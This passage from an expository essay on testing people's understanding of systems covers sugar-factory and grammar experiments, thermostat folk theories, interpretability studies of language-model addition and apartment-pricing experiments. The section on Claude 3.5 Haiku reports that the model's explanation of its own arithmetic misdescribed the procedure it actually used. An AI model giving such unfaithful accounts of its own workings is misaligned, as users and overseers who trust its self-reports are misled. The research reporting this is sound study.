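where P(t) is output in thousands of tons on turn t, W(t) is the workforce in hundreds, and both stay between 1 and 12. If the last output was 5,000 tons and the manager employs 800 workers, the next output is 2 × 8 − 5 = 11, or 11,000 tons. If the manager keeps the same 800 workers, output falls back to 5,000. The program also shifted the output up or down by 1,000 tons on most turns, which made the pattern harder to see.

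Practice made people better at running the factory but no better at answering questions about it. When the experimenters asked them to write down how they did it, many protested that they were "unable to put it into words", according to the review *Implicit learning* (Dienes and Berry, 1997). Others wrote only that they had raised and lowered the workforce to change the sugar level.

This part of the factory result doesn't show that people can predict by a rule they cannot state, although it at first seems to support the idea that the good predictors in the curve experiment knew more than they could say. The factory questionnaire was itself a prediction task, in which people saw a past output and a workforce and had to give the next output. The skilled managers could therefore intervene successfully without being able to predict, even though predicting is the less demanding ability in Speith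 and colleagues' pyramid.

Experiments on artificial grammars offer a closer parallel. People study strings of letters that follow hidden rules, then classify new strings as grammatical or not. Dienes and Berry describe one experiment in which participants classified 63 percent of strings correctly and then wrote down their rules. The experimenters applied those rules to the same task and got only 53 percent right. The participants evidently used some knowledge that they had left out of their written rules.

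Psychologists disagree about whether such knowledge is unconscious. Shanks and St. John argued in 1994 that a fair test must measure exactly the knowledge people use in the task and be sensitive enough to detect everything they consciously know. They concluded that no experiment had satisfactorily shown unconscious learning. Open questions are especially likely to fail the second requirement, because people leave out half-remembered or uncertain knowledge and may recall on a second attempt what they missed on the first.

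The first point was also a problem for the factory questionnaire. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, noticed that good managers keep the factory near its target and so see few of its 144 possible combinations of output and workforce, while bad managers see more and can answer more questions about them. In an experiment with 38 students, those who had seen more combinations in the second round hit the target less often (a correlation of −0.40) but answered more questions correctly (0.37). This explanation is incomplete, because in a second experiment people whose target kept changing saw more combinations than the others but answered fewer questions correctly.

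The idea that people can know a rule without being able to put it into words does not easily explain the curve results. The rule that a peak means A and a valley means B is much easier to state than the factory equation, and 12 of the high scorers did state it. Of the other 11, nine named something definite but wrong, and only two gave no pattern. If they had known the rule but lacked the words, more of them would probably have given blank or vague answers like those of the sugar managers. But some of the nine may have meant the right thing and described it badly. A person who saw the line climb toward a peak and wrote "upward trend" would probably have been marked wrong.

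### What an explanation test adds and gets wrong

A tester who looked only at scores in the group with correct heatmaps would credit 23 people with understanding the classifier. One written question, which takes little effort to add, would cut that number to 12 and identify the other 11 as people whose beliefs need a closer look.

Coding the answers also introduces errors. The coders initially disagreed about 13.5 percent of all answers. If that rate held among the 23 high scorers, about three of their answers were open to dispute. Even if all three came from people who knew the rule but were marked as failing, eight of the 23, or 35 percent, would still not have had the right rule. Coding errors could therefore shrink the gap considerably, but they probably do not account for all of it. The coders may also have made the opposite error, giving credit to someone who briefly mentioned "peaks"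 but understood little else.

Another problem is that people can recite a rule without being able to use it. One student in the *Rules or Weights?* study said that hiding the weights made no difference to him because he remembered them all. If a tester had asked him for the classifier's rule, he could have repeated the weights without being able to apply them. The simulations suggest that someone who relied on those exact weights might have predicted wines no better than chance, which is a good reason to keep the prediction task alongside the explanation test. People can also fail by reciting a poor explanation. Participants shown a badly placed heatmap could accurately describe the stretch of curve it marked and still fail, because that stretch had not determined the label.

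Testers can rely less on how well people explain a rule by letting them point to the features that matter. In one of the grammar experiments reviewed by Dienes and Berry, participants marked the letters that made each string right or wrong. Their marks predicted how accurately they classified the strings, with no significant error, so marking revealed knowledge that free descriptions tend to miss. Participants in the curve experiment could similarly mark the feature that decided a label, or choose from several candidate rules, although a list lets people guess and may suggest an answer they had not thought of.

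Another method uses a second participant instead of coders. Stanley and colleagues had people write instructions for running the sugar factory and measured how well others did by following them. The instructions began to help only some time after the writers had improved, which suggests that people acquired the skill before they could describe it. The same method would give a numerical score to a person's description of an AI, but a high score would not show that the description was true, since instructions based on a wrong rule can also produce correct predictions.

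A tester has reason to care whether good predictors can state the rule they use, even if some know a rule that they cannot state. Dienes and Berry found that such knowledge often carries over poorly to related tasks. In the grammar experiments, people did worse when the same rules governed a new set of letters, though usually still better than chance. A person's inability to state a rule may therefore be a sign that they will do worse on unfamiliar inputs.

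### Why people's own ratings cannot replace it

Many researchers simply ask people whether they understand the system. The Eindhoven researchers had participants rate five statements, including one about whether they understood how the AI worked. Among participants with fully correct heatmaps, 59 percent agreed that they understood it. In the groups whose heatmaps were 70 and 55 percent correct, 40 and 37 percent agreed, although their average scores were barely better than guessing.

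The ratings tracked prediction scores only when the heatmaps were fully correct, and even then the correlations were weak (0.28 to 0.43). In the other groups, most correlations were close to zero. Even with correct heatmaps, the ratings were almost unrelated to accuracy among people who scored below 80 percent. The users who most misunderstand the system would therefore not notice this from their own sense of understanding.

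In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tracked how this sense of understanding changes when people have to use it. They showed people loan requests with an AI's estimate of the risk that each borrower would fail to repay. Colors showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the estimate. Forty people took part in moderated video calls, and 107 worked alone online. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 four times: after exploring the explanations, after writing an account of how the AI worked, after answering eight prediction questions, and after seeing their results.

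| | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Rating after writing an account | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Rating after making predictions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Rating after seeing the results | 3.73 | 3.64 |
| Correct predictions out of 8 | 2.85 | 2.66 |

Guessing would have averaged 1.86 correct predictions, so people had learned something, but much less than they thought. By the end, 63 percent of the supervised participants and 72 percent of the online participants had lowered their first rating of the explained system. Chromik and colleagues interpret this as an illusion of explanatory depth, a term from psychology for people's tendency to believe they understand devices such as bicycles until they have to explain them. The last drop in ratings is weaker evidence for this than the earlier ones, because people had just learned their scores and may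 have adjusted their ratings to match.

Making predictions without feedback did not lower people's confidence, and the supervised group's average rose slightly. Writing an explanation did lower confidence in the supervised group, where 48 percent of participants reduced their rating at that stage. An explanation test can therefore help people notice gaps in their own understanding, but apparently only if they put in effort. Online participants spent about seven minutes writing, compared with eleven in the supervised group, and their ratings hardly changed until they saw how few predictions they had got right.

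## A false theory of the thermostat that works in daily use

People in these experiments held their wrong rules for about an hour. Outside the laboratory, someone can misunderstand a machine for decades and still use it every day to get roughly what they want. The classic example is the home heating thermostat. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, found that many people are wrong about how it works and argued that their mistaken theory often works well for them.

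Kempton called such beliefs folk theories. People learn a folk theory from everyday experience and from one another, whereas specialists learn theirs from scientific literature and controlled experiments. He called them theories because people apply them to many similar situations, make predictions from them and act on those predictions.

### Two theories of one dial

According to the feedback theory, the thermostat switches the furnace on when the room is colder than the setting and off when the room reaches it. The furnace has only one speed, so a higher setting makes it run longer. One Michigan farmer said the furnace would "kick on and off to keep it at that temperature." Heating engineers consider this account simplified but essentially correct.

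According to the valve theory, the dial controls how fast the furnace produces heat. Its clearest advocate was Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, who compared turning the dial to pressing a car's gas pedal. He thought people keep a house at a steady temperature themselves, by matching the heat coming in to the heat escaping. When he was cold, he might turn the dial up high and then turn it down again. But he had a "Calvinist or Puritan feeling" that this was sinful and he ought to choose the final setting and put up with the cold. Whenever he obeyed that feeling, he used the dial just as a believer in the feedback theory would.

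Bill called himself ignorant about thermostats, although he had a detailed theory and consistent habits based on it. He remembered that his parents' furnace used to turn itself on and off at night, which the valve theory could not explain. During the interview, he suggested that some sophisticated thermostats might regulate themselves. Seven months later, he told Kempton that he had forgotten this idea and had probably gone back to using his thermostat as before.

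### The evidence

Kempton estimated that 25 to 50 percent of Americans used at least part of the valve theory, but he had little data. Of the 12 people he interviewed in detail, two described the whole theory and at least three more described part of it. Even if they had been a random sample, five out of 12 would be consistent with a true share from about 15 to 72 percent. He also drew on two surveys by other researchers. In 38 new houses in Wales, 62 percent of residents said that a cold house would warm up faster with the thermostat turned up full. Among 43 college students in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between 24 and 46 percent would turn the dial above the temperature they wanted, depending on what the researchers had asked them beforehand.

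For evidence of behavior, Kempton used records from 26 identical townhouses in New Jersey, where Princeton researchers had logged thermostat settings every hour for two years. In one of the two houses he picked out, the setting usually changed when people got up, came home or went to bed. In the other, someone adjusted the dial at least hourly whenever anyone was awake, over a range from 61 to 85°F. Kempton attributed the second pattern to the valve theory, but he had not interviewed either household, and he acknowledged that a family quarrel over the temperature could produce the same record.

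Kempton narrowed this gap in a later study of seven Michigan houses, *Homeowner's Models of the Heating System and Heat Loss*, which combined interviews with recorded thermostat settings. One resident was Jonelle, whose thermostat setting varied irregularly between 50 and 86°F. In her first interview, she explained correctly that the furnace comes on when the house has cooled, and Kempton at first misjudged what she believed. In the second, she said that she turned the dial to 85 to get the house hot, though she didn't want it to reach 85, and then turned it back down. She thought that the furnace switched itself on and off and also that it gave more heat at higher settings. Kempton suspected that most people combine the two theories in a similar way, which is a reason not to rely on a single explanation test.

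### Prediction by prediction

The two theories lead to different answers on several practical questions:

| Question | Valve theory | Simple feedback theory | Typical house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do higher settings burn more fuel? | Yes | No prediction | Yes |
| Does turning the dial down at night save fuel? | Yes | Some believers say no | Yes |
| Does a higher setting heat the house faster? | Yes | No | No |
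| Does cold weather call for a higher setting? | Yes | No | Often, for drafty rooms |
| Does a steady temperature require frequent adjustment? | Yes | No | No |

The valve theory is right about fuel for the wrong reason. A house loses heat in proportion to the difference between the indoor temperature T(in) and the outdoor temperature T(out). To keep the house at a steady temperature, the furnace has to replace what escapes, so it must run for a fraction of the time equal to

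k × (T(in) − T(out)) / Q,

where k is the heat lost per hour for each degree of difference and Q is the heat the furnace produces in an hour of running. Suppose that k is 1 unit, Q is 60 units and the temperature outside is 30°F. With the thermostat at 65°F, the house loses 35 units an hour and the furnace runs for 35 minutes in every hour. At 70°F it runs for 40 minutes. Averaged over a day, its output rises in step with the dial, just as it would if the dial were a valve.

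The same reasoning explains why turning the dial down at night saves fuel. If a house starts and ends the day at the same temperature, the furnace must supply exactly as much heat as escapes, and less escapes while the house is cooler. Pritoni, Meier and colleagues (2015), in *Energy efficiency and the misuse of programmable thermostats*, cite simulations in which lowering the setting by 2 to 4°C for eight hours a night cut heating bills by 5 to 15 percent. Yet one woman told Kempton that her husband, who held the feedback theory, would not accept this. He thought warming the house and everything in it from 55 back to 65°F would take more fuel than leaving it at 65. He overlooked the fuel the furnace saves while the house cools and stays cool.

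The valve theory is wrong about the speed of heating. A furnace heating a house from 55°F to 70°F runs without a break until the house reaches 70, whether the dial is at 70 or 85. But Kempton found some merit in turning the dial up too far. People who come into a cold house still feel cold when the air reaches its normal temperature, because their clothes, the walls and the furniture warm up more slowly. They will be more comfortable if they overheat the air for a while and then return to the normal setting. Kempton claimed that this practice follows from the valve theory and not from the feedback theory.

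That claim is doubtful. The feedback theory describes how the dial controls the temperature, and people who believe it can still want any temperature. Someone who believes it and feels cold at 70 can choose 75 for half an hour. Someone who believes the valve theory could also make the husband's mistake, by reasoning that the furnace will have to burn harder in the morning to make up for the night. Both predictions depend on further beliefs, about comfort in the first case and heat loss in the second. Kempton's better argument is that the valve theory leads people to the right practice with less effort. People who believe the feedback theory have to learn something about heat loss to reach the same practice, and few will bother.

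The valve theory also makes extra work for people who believe it, because they keep adjusting a device that would hold the temperature by itself. They waste fuel if they forget to turn the dial back down, though Jonelle's household did not seem to. With a rough correction for the weather, the household's energy use was higher the following year, when a new head of household left the thermostat at one slightly higher setting all day.

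Daily use gives people little reason to doubt the valve theory. A cold house does get warm with the dial at 85, and the owner never sees how quickly it would have warmed at 70. Some experiences seem to confirm the theory. Jonelle noticed that turning the dial up to 70 seemed to do nothing, while turning it higher made the furnace start. An ordinary thermostat would behave the same way if the room were already at 70.

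### Usefulness and extendability

Kempton argued that a folk theory should be judged by how well it meets its users' needs, which for a thermostat are staying comfortable and not spending too much. By that standard, he thought the valve theory was about as good as the feedback theory. People could see that the valve theory is false by looking inside a thermostat, but few ever do.

Kempton also explained that experts prefer the feedback theory because a person can get from it to the full engineering account by adding details, such as how heat escapes from a house. The husband who objected to turning the heating down at night needed only one more fact. A believer in the valve theory must eventually give it up and accept that the dial works a switch. Until then, the believer has to repair the theory separately for each problem, and Kempton counted Bill's Calvinism among these repairs. He added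 that people tend to choose the feedback theory on their own when they can see how the heating operates.

Even so, Kempton did not recommend converting everyone to the feedback theory. He estimated that changes in thermostat use since the 1973 oil embargo were saving American households about $5 billion a year. If converts drew the husband's conclusion and stopped turning the heating down at night, they would lose far more than they gained by adjusting the dial less.

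Later research supports his concern about an incomplete feedback theory. Revell and Stanton (2015), in *When energy saving advice leads to more, rather than less, consumption*, studied three households that all held the feedback theory but ran their boilers for different lengths of time. They traced the differences to what the theory leaves out, namely how warm air moves around a home and how heat loss depends on indoor and outdoor temperatures.

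Usefulness seems the better standard for someone who will only ever operate the same thermostat, while extendability seems better for someone who may have to repair, replace or explain it. A prediction test limited to everyday situations measures only usefulness.

### What later studies found

Many people still believe that a higher thermostat setting heats a house faster. Pritoni and colleagues surveyed 192 Americans online in 2010, and more than a third agreed with this. About a third thought that turning the heating down at night or in an empty house uses more energy.

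But people can believe that a higher setting warms the house faster without holding the valve theory. In *Mental models* (2017), Goodhew, Pahl and colleagues interviewed 25 people in the UK. Twelve described a feedback mechanism, four described a valve and nine had no clear picture. Nine of the 25 expected a higher setting to warm the house faster, and since only four people had described a valve, at least five of the nine held this belief without describing one. This weakens Kempton's estimate, because both outside surveys he used asked only about faster heating.

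Behavior is also an unreliable guide to what people believe. Revell (2015), in *Mental Models*, examined six householders in Southampton, England, most of them overseas students who were new to central heating. One reported using the thermostat as the feedback theory recommends but did not hold that theory. Another held the theory but sometimes used the dial as if it were a valve.

This is a problem for the largest of these field studies, *Revisiting Home Heat Control Theories through a UK Care Home Field Trial* (Aragon, James and Gauthier, 2022). The researchers analyzed about a year of settings from 47 flats in a Portsmouth care home, with a gap of some months when the recording system failed. Each radiator had a device that let residents choose a temperature. The researchers sorted the flats into three groups by how often residents changed the setting. In living rooms, the median number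 of changes was 2 in the low group, 13 in the middle group and 167 in the high group. They concluded that only the middle group, 49 percent of the flats, used the devices in a way consistent with how the devices work.

That percentage is weak evidence of how many residents understood the devices. The researchers set the group boundaries so that roughly a quarter of the flats fell into the low group and a quarter into the high group, so about half would be in the middle whatever the residents believed. Residents in the middle group also adjusted their heating more in cold weather, which the researchers took as a sign of the feedback theory. But Kempton had associated turning the heating up in cold weather with the valve theory, because someone who trusts a thermostat to hold the temperature has no obvious reason to do it.

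The high group does not fit the valve theory well either. These residents often switched between the lowest and highest settings, 10 and 30°C. The building's old radiator valves could only be fully open or fully closed, and Aragon and colleagues think residents may have kept using the new devices in the same way. The researchers did not interview residents about their theories, so they could not check this.

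### Where errors cancel or never arise

A furnace's fuel use is its burn rate multiplied by its running time. The valve theory says that a higher setting makes the furnace burn fuel faster, when in fact it burns at the same rate for longer. The theory is wrong about both rate and time, but the two errors offset each other, so it correctly predicts that the furnace will use more fuel. A tester who asked people only to predict fuel use would not detect the error, just as one who asked them only to predict a language model's sums could miss a false belief about how the model adds.

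Other errors survive because the cases that would expose them rarely come up. In the seven-house study, all the homeowners who gave clear answers thought that a house loses heat in proportion to the volume of heated space, when the loss actually depends on the area of the outside surfaces. To tell the two beliefs apart, Kempton asked whether closing off a room with no outside walls would save fuel. Few American houses have a large room of that kind. The rooms people closed off all had outside walls, so closing them did save heat, and the false belief had "no measurable consequences." It could still mislead someone choosing between closing off an ordinary room and a slightly smaller extension with three outside walls.

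New equipment can create such cases. In *When mental models grow (c)old*, Bremer describes an experiment in which 14 people responded to scenarios involving an automated heating system. When the system warmed a room ahead of schedule so that it would be comfortable on time, nine tried to lower the target temperature. When it switched the heating off because demand on the energy network was high, seven wanted to override it, for example by raising the temperature. Some may simply have wanted to be warm, but Bremer thinks people kept applying ideas they had learned from older thermostats.

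## Predicting a language model's sums without knowing how it adds

The valve theory of the thermostat gets at least some predictions wrong, but a false belief about how a language model does arithmetic can lead to a correct prediction every time the model answers correctly. A user might believe that the model adds the way children learn to at school, starting from the right and carrying the one. He would predict that it will answer 95 to 36 + 59, and he would be right. But researchers who looked inside one such model found that it used a different method.

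### Two pathways to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a substitute that is easier to interpret and approximates the model's internal activity with 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often have a recognizable meaning. They used the substitute to trace which features influenced which others as it produced an answer, then tested their conclusions by altering features in the original model.

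For 36 + 59, they found two pathways running side by side:

- **Rough size:** A feature for adding a number near 57 feeds one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. That feature feeds another for sums near 92.
- **Last digit:** A feature for adding a number that ends in 9 feeds one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. That feature feeds another for sums ending in 5.

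Together these give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. Roughly, the model picks the number closest to its estimate that has the right last digit. This works whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, and requires no carrying. The user's belief is partly right, since the model has memorized, as schoolchildren do, that 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. But the 9 in 95 comes from the estimate, not from adding 3, 5 and a carried 1.

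The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the answer in that same conversation and found the same features as before, so the reply misdescribed how the model had done the sum. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process that shaped its internal workings.

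The researchers' account of how the model adds is incomplete. They say that tracing gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful diagrams leave out much of what the model does.

### The same answers from different procedures

The neuroscientist David Marr separated three questions about any system that processes information: what it computes and why, what procedure it uses, and how its physical parts carry out that procedure. A cash register, one of his examples, computes sums, but it could use any of several procedures, and gears or electronics could carry them out. The user knows what the model computes but is wrong about the procedure.

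More correct answers won't reveal the user's mistake about the model's method. The loan officer's income rule failed on diagnostic items, but a sum that the model gets right can't distinguish between two correct methods of addition, because both give the same answer. Counterfactual questions don't help either, since both methods would give 94 if 59 became 58. The user can also predict the answer without any belief about the method, by doing the sum himself.

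His predictions would also be right for a model that did no arithmetic itself. In *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro usually worked out sums with a short program when it was allowed to run code.

### Other accounts of addition in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three other models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B. They found that the models represent each number by a position on a line and on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On a circle of period T, the number a sits at the angle

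2πa / T.

The numbers 6, 16 and 36 share a position on the circle of period 10, so this circle represents the last digit. The model adds by moving around the circle like a clock hand, so nine steps from 6 lead to 5. The line and circles together form a helix.

To check that GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers took its internal representation of a number from one sum and inserted it while the model worked on another. This pushed the model toward the first sum's answer. A replacement built from the helix alone had up to about 86 percent of the real representation's effect. But the researchers couldn't isolate the step that turns the positions of two numbers into the position of their sum.

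In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) described a "bag of heuristics" in which individual neurons, the model's basic computing units, follow simple rules. One neuron becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180 and makes answers in that range more likely, which helps to produce 158 for 226 − 68. Other neurons respond to features such as whether the first number is even. Each neuron has only a small effect, and the answer depends on many of them combined. When the researchers silenced all the neurons that followed one type of rule, accuracy on the problems to which it applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent.

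All three accounts describe models that combine partial information about a sum, such as its rough size and its last digit, and none reports the school method. But Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a single algorithm, while Nikankin and colleagues describe a collection of rules, even though both groups examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Access to a model's internals therefore doesn't guarantee agreement about its procedure. The two descriptions may be compatible, because the neurons could apply their rules to positions on the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark found some support for this in GPT-J. When they replaced the inputs to its most important neurons with values from a helix-based formula, the model kept about three-quarters of its performance.

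The user's belief comes closer to the truth for some other models. Nikankin and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to models that read numbers one digit at a time. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied such a model, Qwen3-4B, as it added three ten-digit numbers. It writes its answer from left to right, so it has to judge the carry into each column before it has written the digits further right. They found that its internal activity tracks a continuous quantity, which they call the carry potential:

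Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …,

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the ones column to 11. For the hundreds digit, Φ is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives a carry of 1, and the digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6. This model does carry, but it estimates the carry, whereas a schoolchild works it out exactly from the columns already added.

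### What wrong answers reveal

Different procedures can give the same right answers and still tend to go wrong in different ways. What errors to expect from each method is a matter of inference. If a model answered 85 to 36 + 59, the user might suspect a dropped carry. But the two pathways would also produce 85 if the estimate of size were 83 instead of 92. The more useful errors are ones that a mistake in carrying could not easily produce:

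| Sum | Wrong answer | Could a carrying mistake explain it? | Could a wrong estimate of size explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 = 95 | 85 | Yes, a dropped carry | Yes |
| 36 + 59 = 95 | 105 | No | Yes |
| 32 + 46 = 78 | 88 | Yes, an unnecessary carry | Yes |
| 32 + 46 = 78 | 68 | No | Yes |

One such error proves little, since someone using the school method could answer 68 by adding 3 and 4 wrongly. But such mistakes should make the last digit wrong about as often as the tens digit. If nearly all errors leave the last digit right, even on sums that need no carry, the school method is a poor explanation.

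Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a test of this sort on GPT-J, which got 19.5 percent of its sums wrong. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7 percent were exactly 10 too low and 27.9 percent exactly 10 too high. The sums that came out 10 too low were not significantly more likely to need a carry than the other sums GPT-J got wrong. If dropped carries had caused all the low answers, every one of those sums would have needed a carry, compared with about 45 percent of sums in general, because 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits add up to 10 or more. The researchers instead attribute these errors to the final step, in which the model's scores for possible answers tend to rise and fall every ten numbers. When the right answer is 95, both 85 and 105 therefore get higher scores too.

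At first, errors on longer sums seem to fit the user's theory better. Bie and colleagues gave several leading models of 2025 pairs of numbers to add, each up to 100 digits long. Most mistakes were either alignment errors, where the model shifted one number sideways before adding, or carrying errors, where it carried when a column added up to 9 or failed to carry when a column added up to 10. Together these made up 92.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9 percent of GPT-5's.

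But someone using the school method has no obvious reason to forget a carry more often at 10 than at 15. Estimating the carry would explain the pattern better. A column total of 9 puts the carry potential between 0.9 and 1, and a total of 10 puts it between 1 and 1.1, so a small misjudgment can give the wrong carry. Wen and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's errors cluster near such thresholds. They modeled its estimate as the true carry potential plus random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05. With that much noise, a carry potential of 1.02 leads to an error about a third of the time, and one of 1.5 almost never does. The larger models may estimate carries in the same way, but this is a guess, because Bie and colleagues examined only their answers.

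### Altering the model's internal parts

Researchers with access to a model's internals can change one part and see how the answer changes. Lindsey and colleagues did this with the feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, which also becomes active outside ordinary sums. In one text, the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model predicted 1998.

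This is good evidence that the feature controls the last digit, but it doesn't rule out the school method. Both 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 produce a carry of 1, so a model that used the school method could also have changed its answer to 1998. Swapping in a feature for numbers that end in 1 and 2 would be a better test, though this is again an inference. In 36 + 59, a model using the school method would then write 3, carry nothing and answer 83, while a model with two pathways would still estimate a sum near 92 and answer 93.

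Wen and colleagues pushed Qwen3-4B's internal state in the direction that represents a higher or lower carry, and the model's output switched between 4 and 5. A smaller push was enough when the state was already close to the threshold. This is stronger evidence that the model uses the carry potential than finding it inside the model, since a model can contain information that it doesn't use.

### Does the user need to know?

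The user arguably understands all that matters for sums, because he wants correct totals and knows that the model computes totals. His false belief also predicts better than the wrong rules in the feed experiment, because it never fails where the model is right.

The gap matters when the model makes mistakes. Bie and colleagues found that every model that worked without code became much less accurate on long numbers, and most made errors even at 20 digits. The school method works for numbers of any length, so a user who believes the model uses it has little reason to trust a 50-digit answer less than a two-digit one. The user may also choose a poor way to check answers. More than 70 percent of GPT-J's wrong numbers were off by exactly 10, so checking only the last digit would miss them.

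The user could learn most of this from a record of the model's mistakes, without knowing anything about its internals, and the record would extend his functional understanding to cases where the model fails. Knowing how the model works mainly helps people anticipate mistakes they haven't yet seen. For example, GPT-5 processes digits in groups of three, and Bie and colleagues found that it was more accurate on numbers whose length was a multiple of three, a pattern that school arithmetic would not lead a user to expect.

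A record of mistakes would not keep him from believing the model's false account of its own method. If he asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it adds, the reply would confirm what he already believed. He could even pass an explanation test if the tester had taken the answer key from the model's reply. The reply explains why 95 is right, which may be all some users want, but not how the model reached 95.

Anthropic's plain-language summary of the research points out that people don't know all the details of how their own brains work either. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can sometimes describe their internal states accurately, though not consistently. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates whether training can make such descriptions faithful. To find out whether the user is right about carrying, a tester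 still has to compare the user's belief with the model's errors or its internal workings.

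## Predicting a pricing model while missing its mistakes

When a model estimates what an apartment will sell for, users can't look up the answer in advance, so they have to judge whether to believe the estimate. Understanding the model might help them notice when it goes wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this and found that people who could see how a model worked were worse at correcting one of its large mistakes than people who could not.

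### Pricing apartments

In the first experiment, 1,250 people recruited online estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. They saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway. About a fifth worked alone, and the rest had help from one of two models. One model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other used all eight facts. Some participants saw their model's formula, and others saw only its prices. The two models gave the same rounded price for every apartment but one, so all the groups with a model received advice of nearly the same quality.

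The simpler formula was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

After practicing on ten apartments, participants saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what price the model would give, saw the price it gave, and then made their own estimate. The same people therefore predicted the model's output and made a decision with its help.

The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The researchers had invented one of them, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula values it at $1,516,000, of which $700,000 comes from the second and third bathrooms. An invented apartment has no selling price, but the researchers were confident that this valuation was much too high.

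| Version of the model | Average error in predicting its price | Average gap between own estimate and its price | Average estimate for the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two facts, formula shown | $132,000 | $155,000 | $1.48 million |
| Eight facts, formula shown | $261,000 | $164,000 | $1.38 million |
| Two facts, formula hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $1.36 million |
| Eight facts, formula hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $1.25 million |

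The first two columns of figures, from the version published in 2021, cover the ten ordinary apartments. People who saw the short formula predicted the model's prices most accurately, as the researchers had expected. People who saw the long one predicted them least accurately, so showing the formula helped only when it was simple enough to use.

Predicting the model well did not lead people to follow it more closely. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better to copy its prices. Participants who saw the short formula reported more confidence in their model's prices than those who saw none of the eight-fact model's workings, but both groups strayed from their model's prices by about the same amount.

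For the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw either formula gave estimates about $125,000 closer to the model's excessive price than people who saw no formula. General distrust of a hidden model can't explain this difference, because for ordinary apartments, the people who saw no formula gave estimates slightly closer to the model's than those who saw one.

The second unusual apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. The simpler model priced it at $1,190,000, and it sold for $649,000. All four groups' estimates differed from the model's by similar amounts, but people who saw a formula estimated the selling price less accurately. People who had no model did better than those who had one.

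These comparisons are between groups, so they do not show that the individuals who predicted best were the ones who missed the mistakes. There is also no simple trade-off between predicting the model and catching its mistakes. The group with the long formula predicted worst, but it did no better on the three-bathroom apartment than the group that saw only the two-fact model's prices.

### Why seeing the formula hurt

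A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same main results. In a third, about 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they learned that there was a model. They then saw the model's prices and revised their estimates. This time, seeing the formula did no harm.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offered two reasons. One is information overload. A screen full of numbers about the model may distract people from the apartment and make them overlook its odd layout. Estimating the price first would make them look at each apartment properly. The other reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one already has in mind. In the first two experiments, participants gave their own estimate while their guess of the model's prediction was still on the screen. People who knew the short formula had correctly guessed that the model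 would predict a high price. People who saw no formula tended to assume that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed too low. This false belief made them worse at predicting the model, but it may have made them better at pricing the apartment by keeping their own estimates low.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-fact model, tested this explanation. The researchers removed the step in which people guessed the model's price. They showed half the participants a message in red, pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to consider it. Without the message, people valued the three-bathroom apartment at $1.43 million on average if they saw the formula and $1.32 million if they didn't. With the message, both groups averaged $1.27 million.

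The gap appeared even when nobody had guessed the model's price, so anchoring on those guesses can't be the whole explanation. The effect of the message fits the overload account. But the message also included instructions on what to do about the layout, and some people may have lowered their estimates simply to comply. The researchers did not measure what people looked at.

A pilot for the third experiment points to another possible cause. People who had used the short formula on earlier apartments gave first estimates for new ones that were close to the model's prices, before they had seen those prices. The researchers suspect that these participants had learned to count $350,000 for each bathroom. People who have come to value apartments as the model does will find nothing strange in its prices, however well they can predict them.

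Rismani and colleagues found that people who knew how their writing assistant worked left more errors in their letters. They suspected that these people trusted the assistant too much, but the apartment experiments suggest that poor attention can have the same effect.

### The same explanations in two tests

People have to pay attention to an AI to complete a task that asks them to predict its outputs. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) suspected that this makes prediction tasks a poor guide to how people behave when making their own decisions. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, they tested the same two kinds of explanation in both situations.

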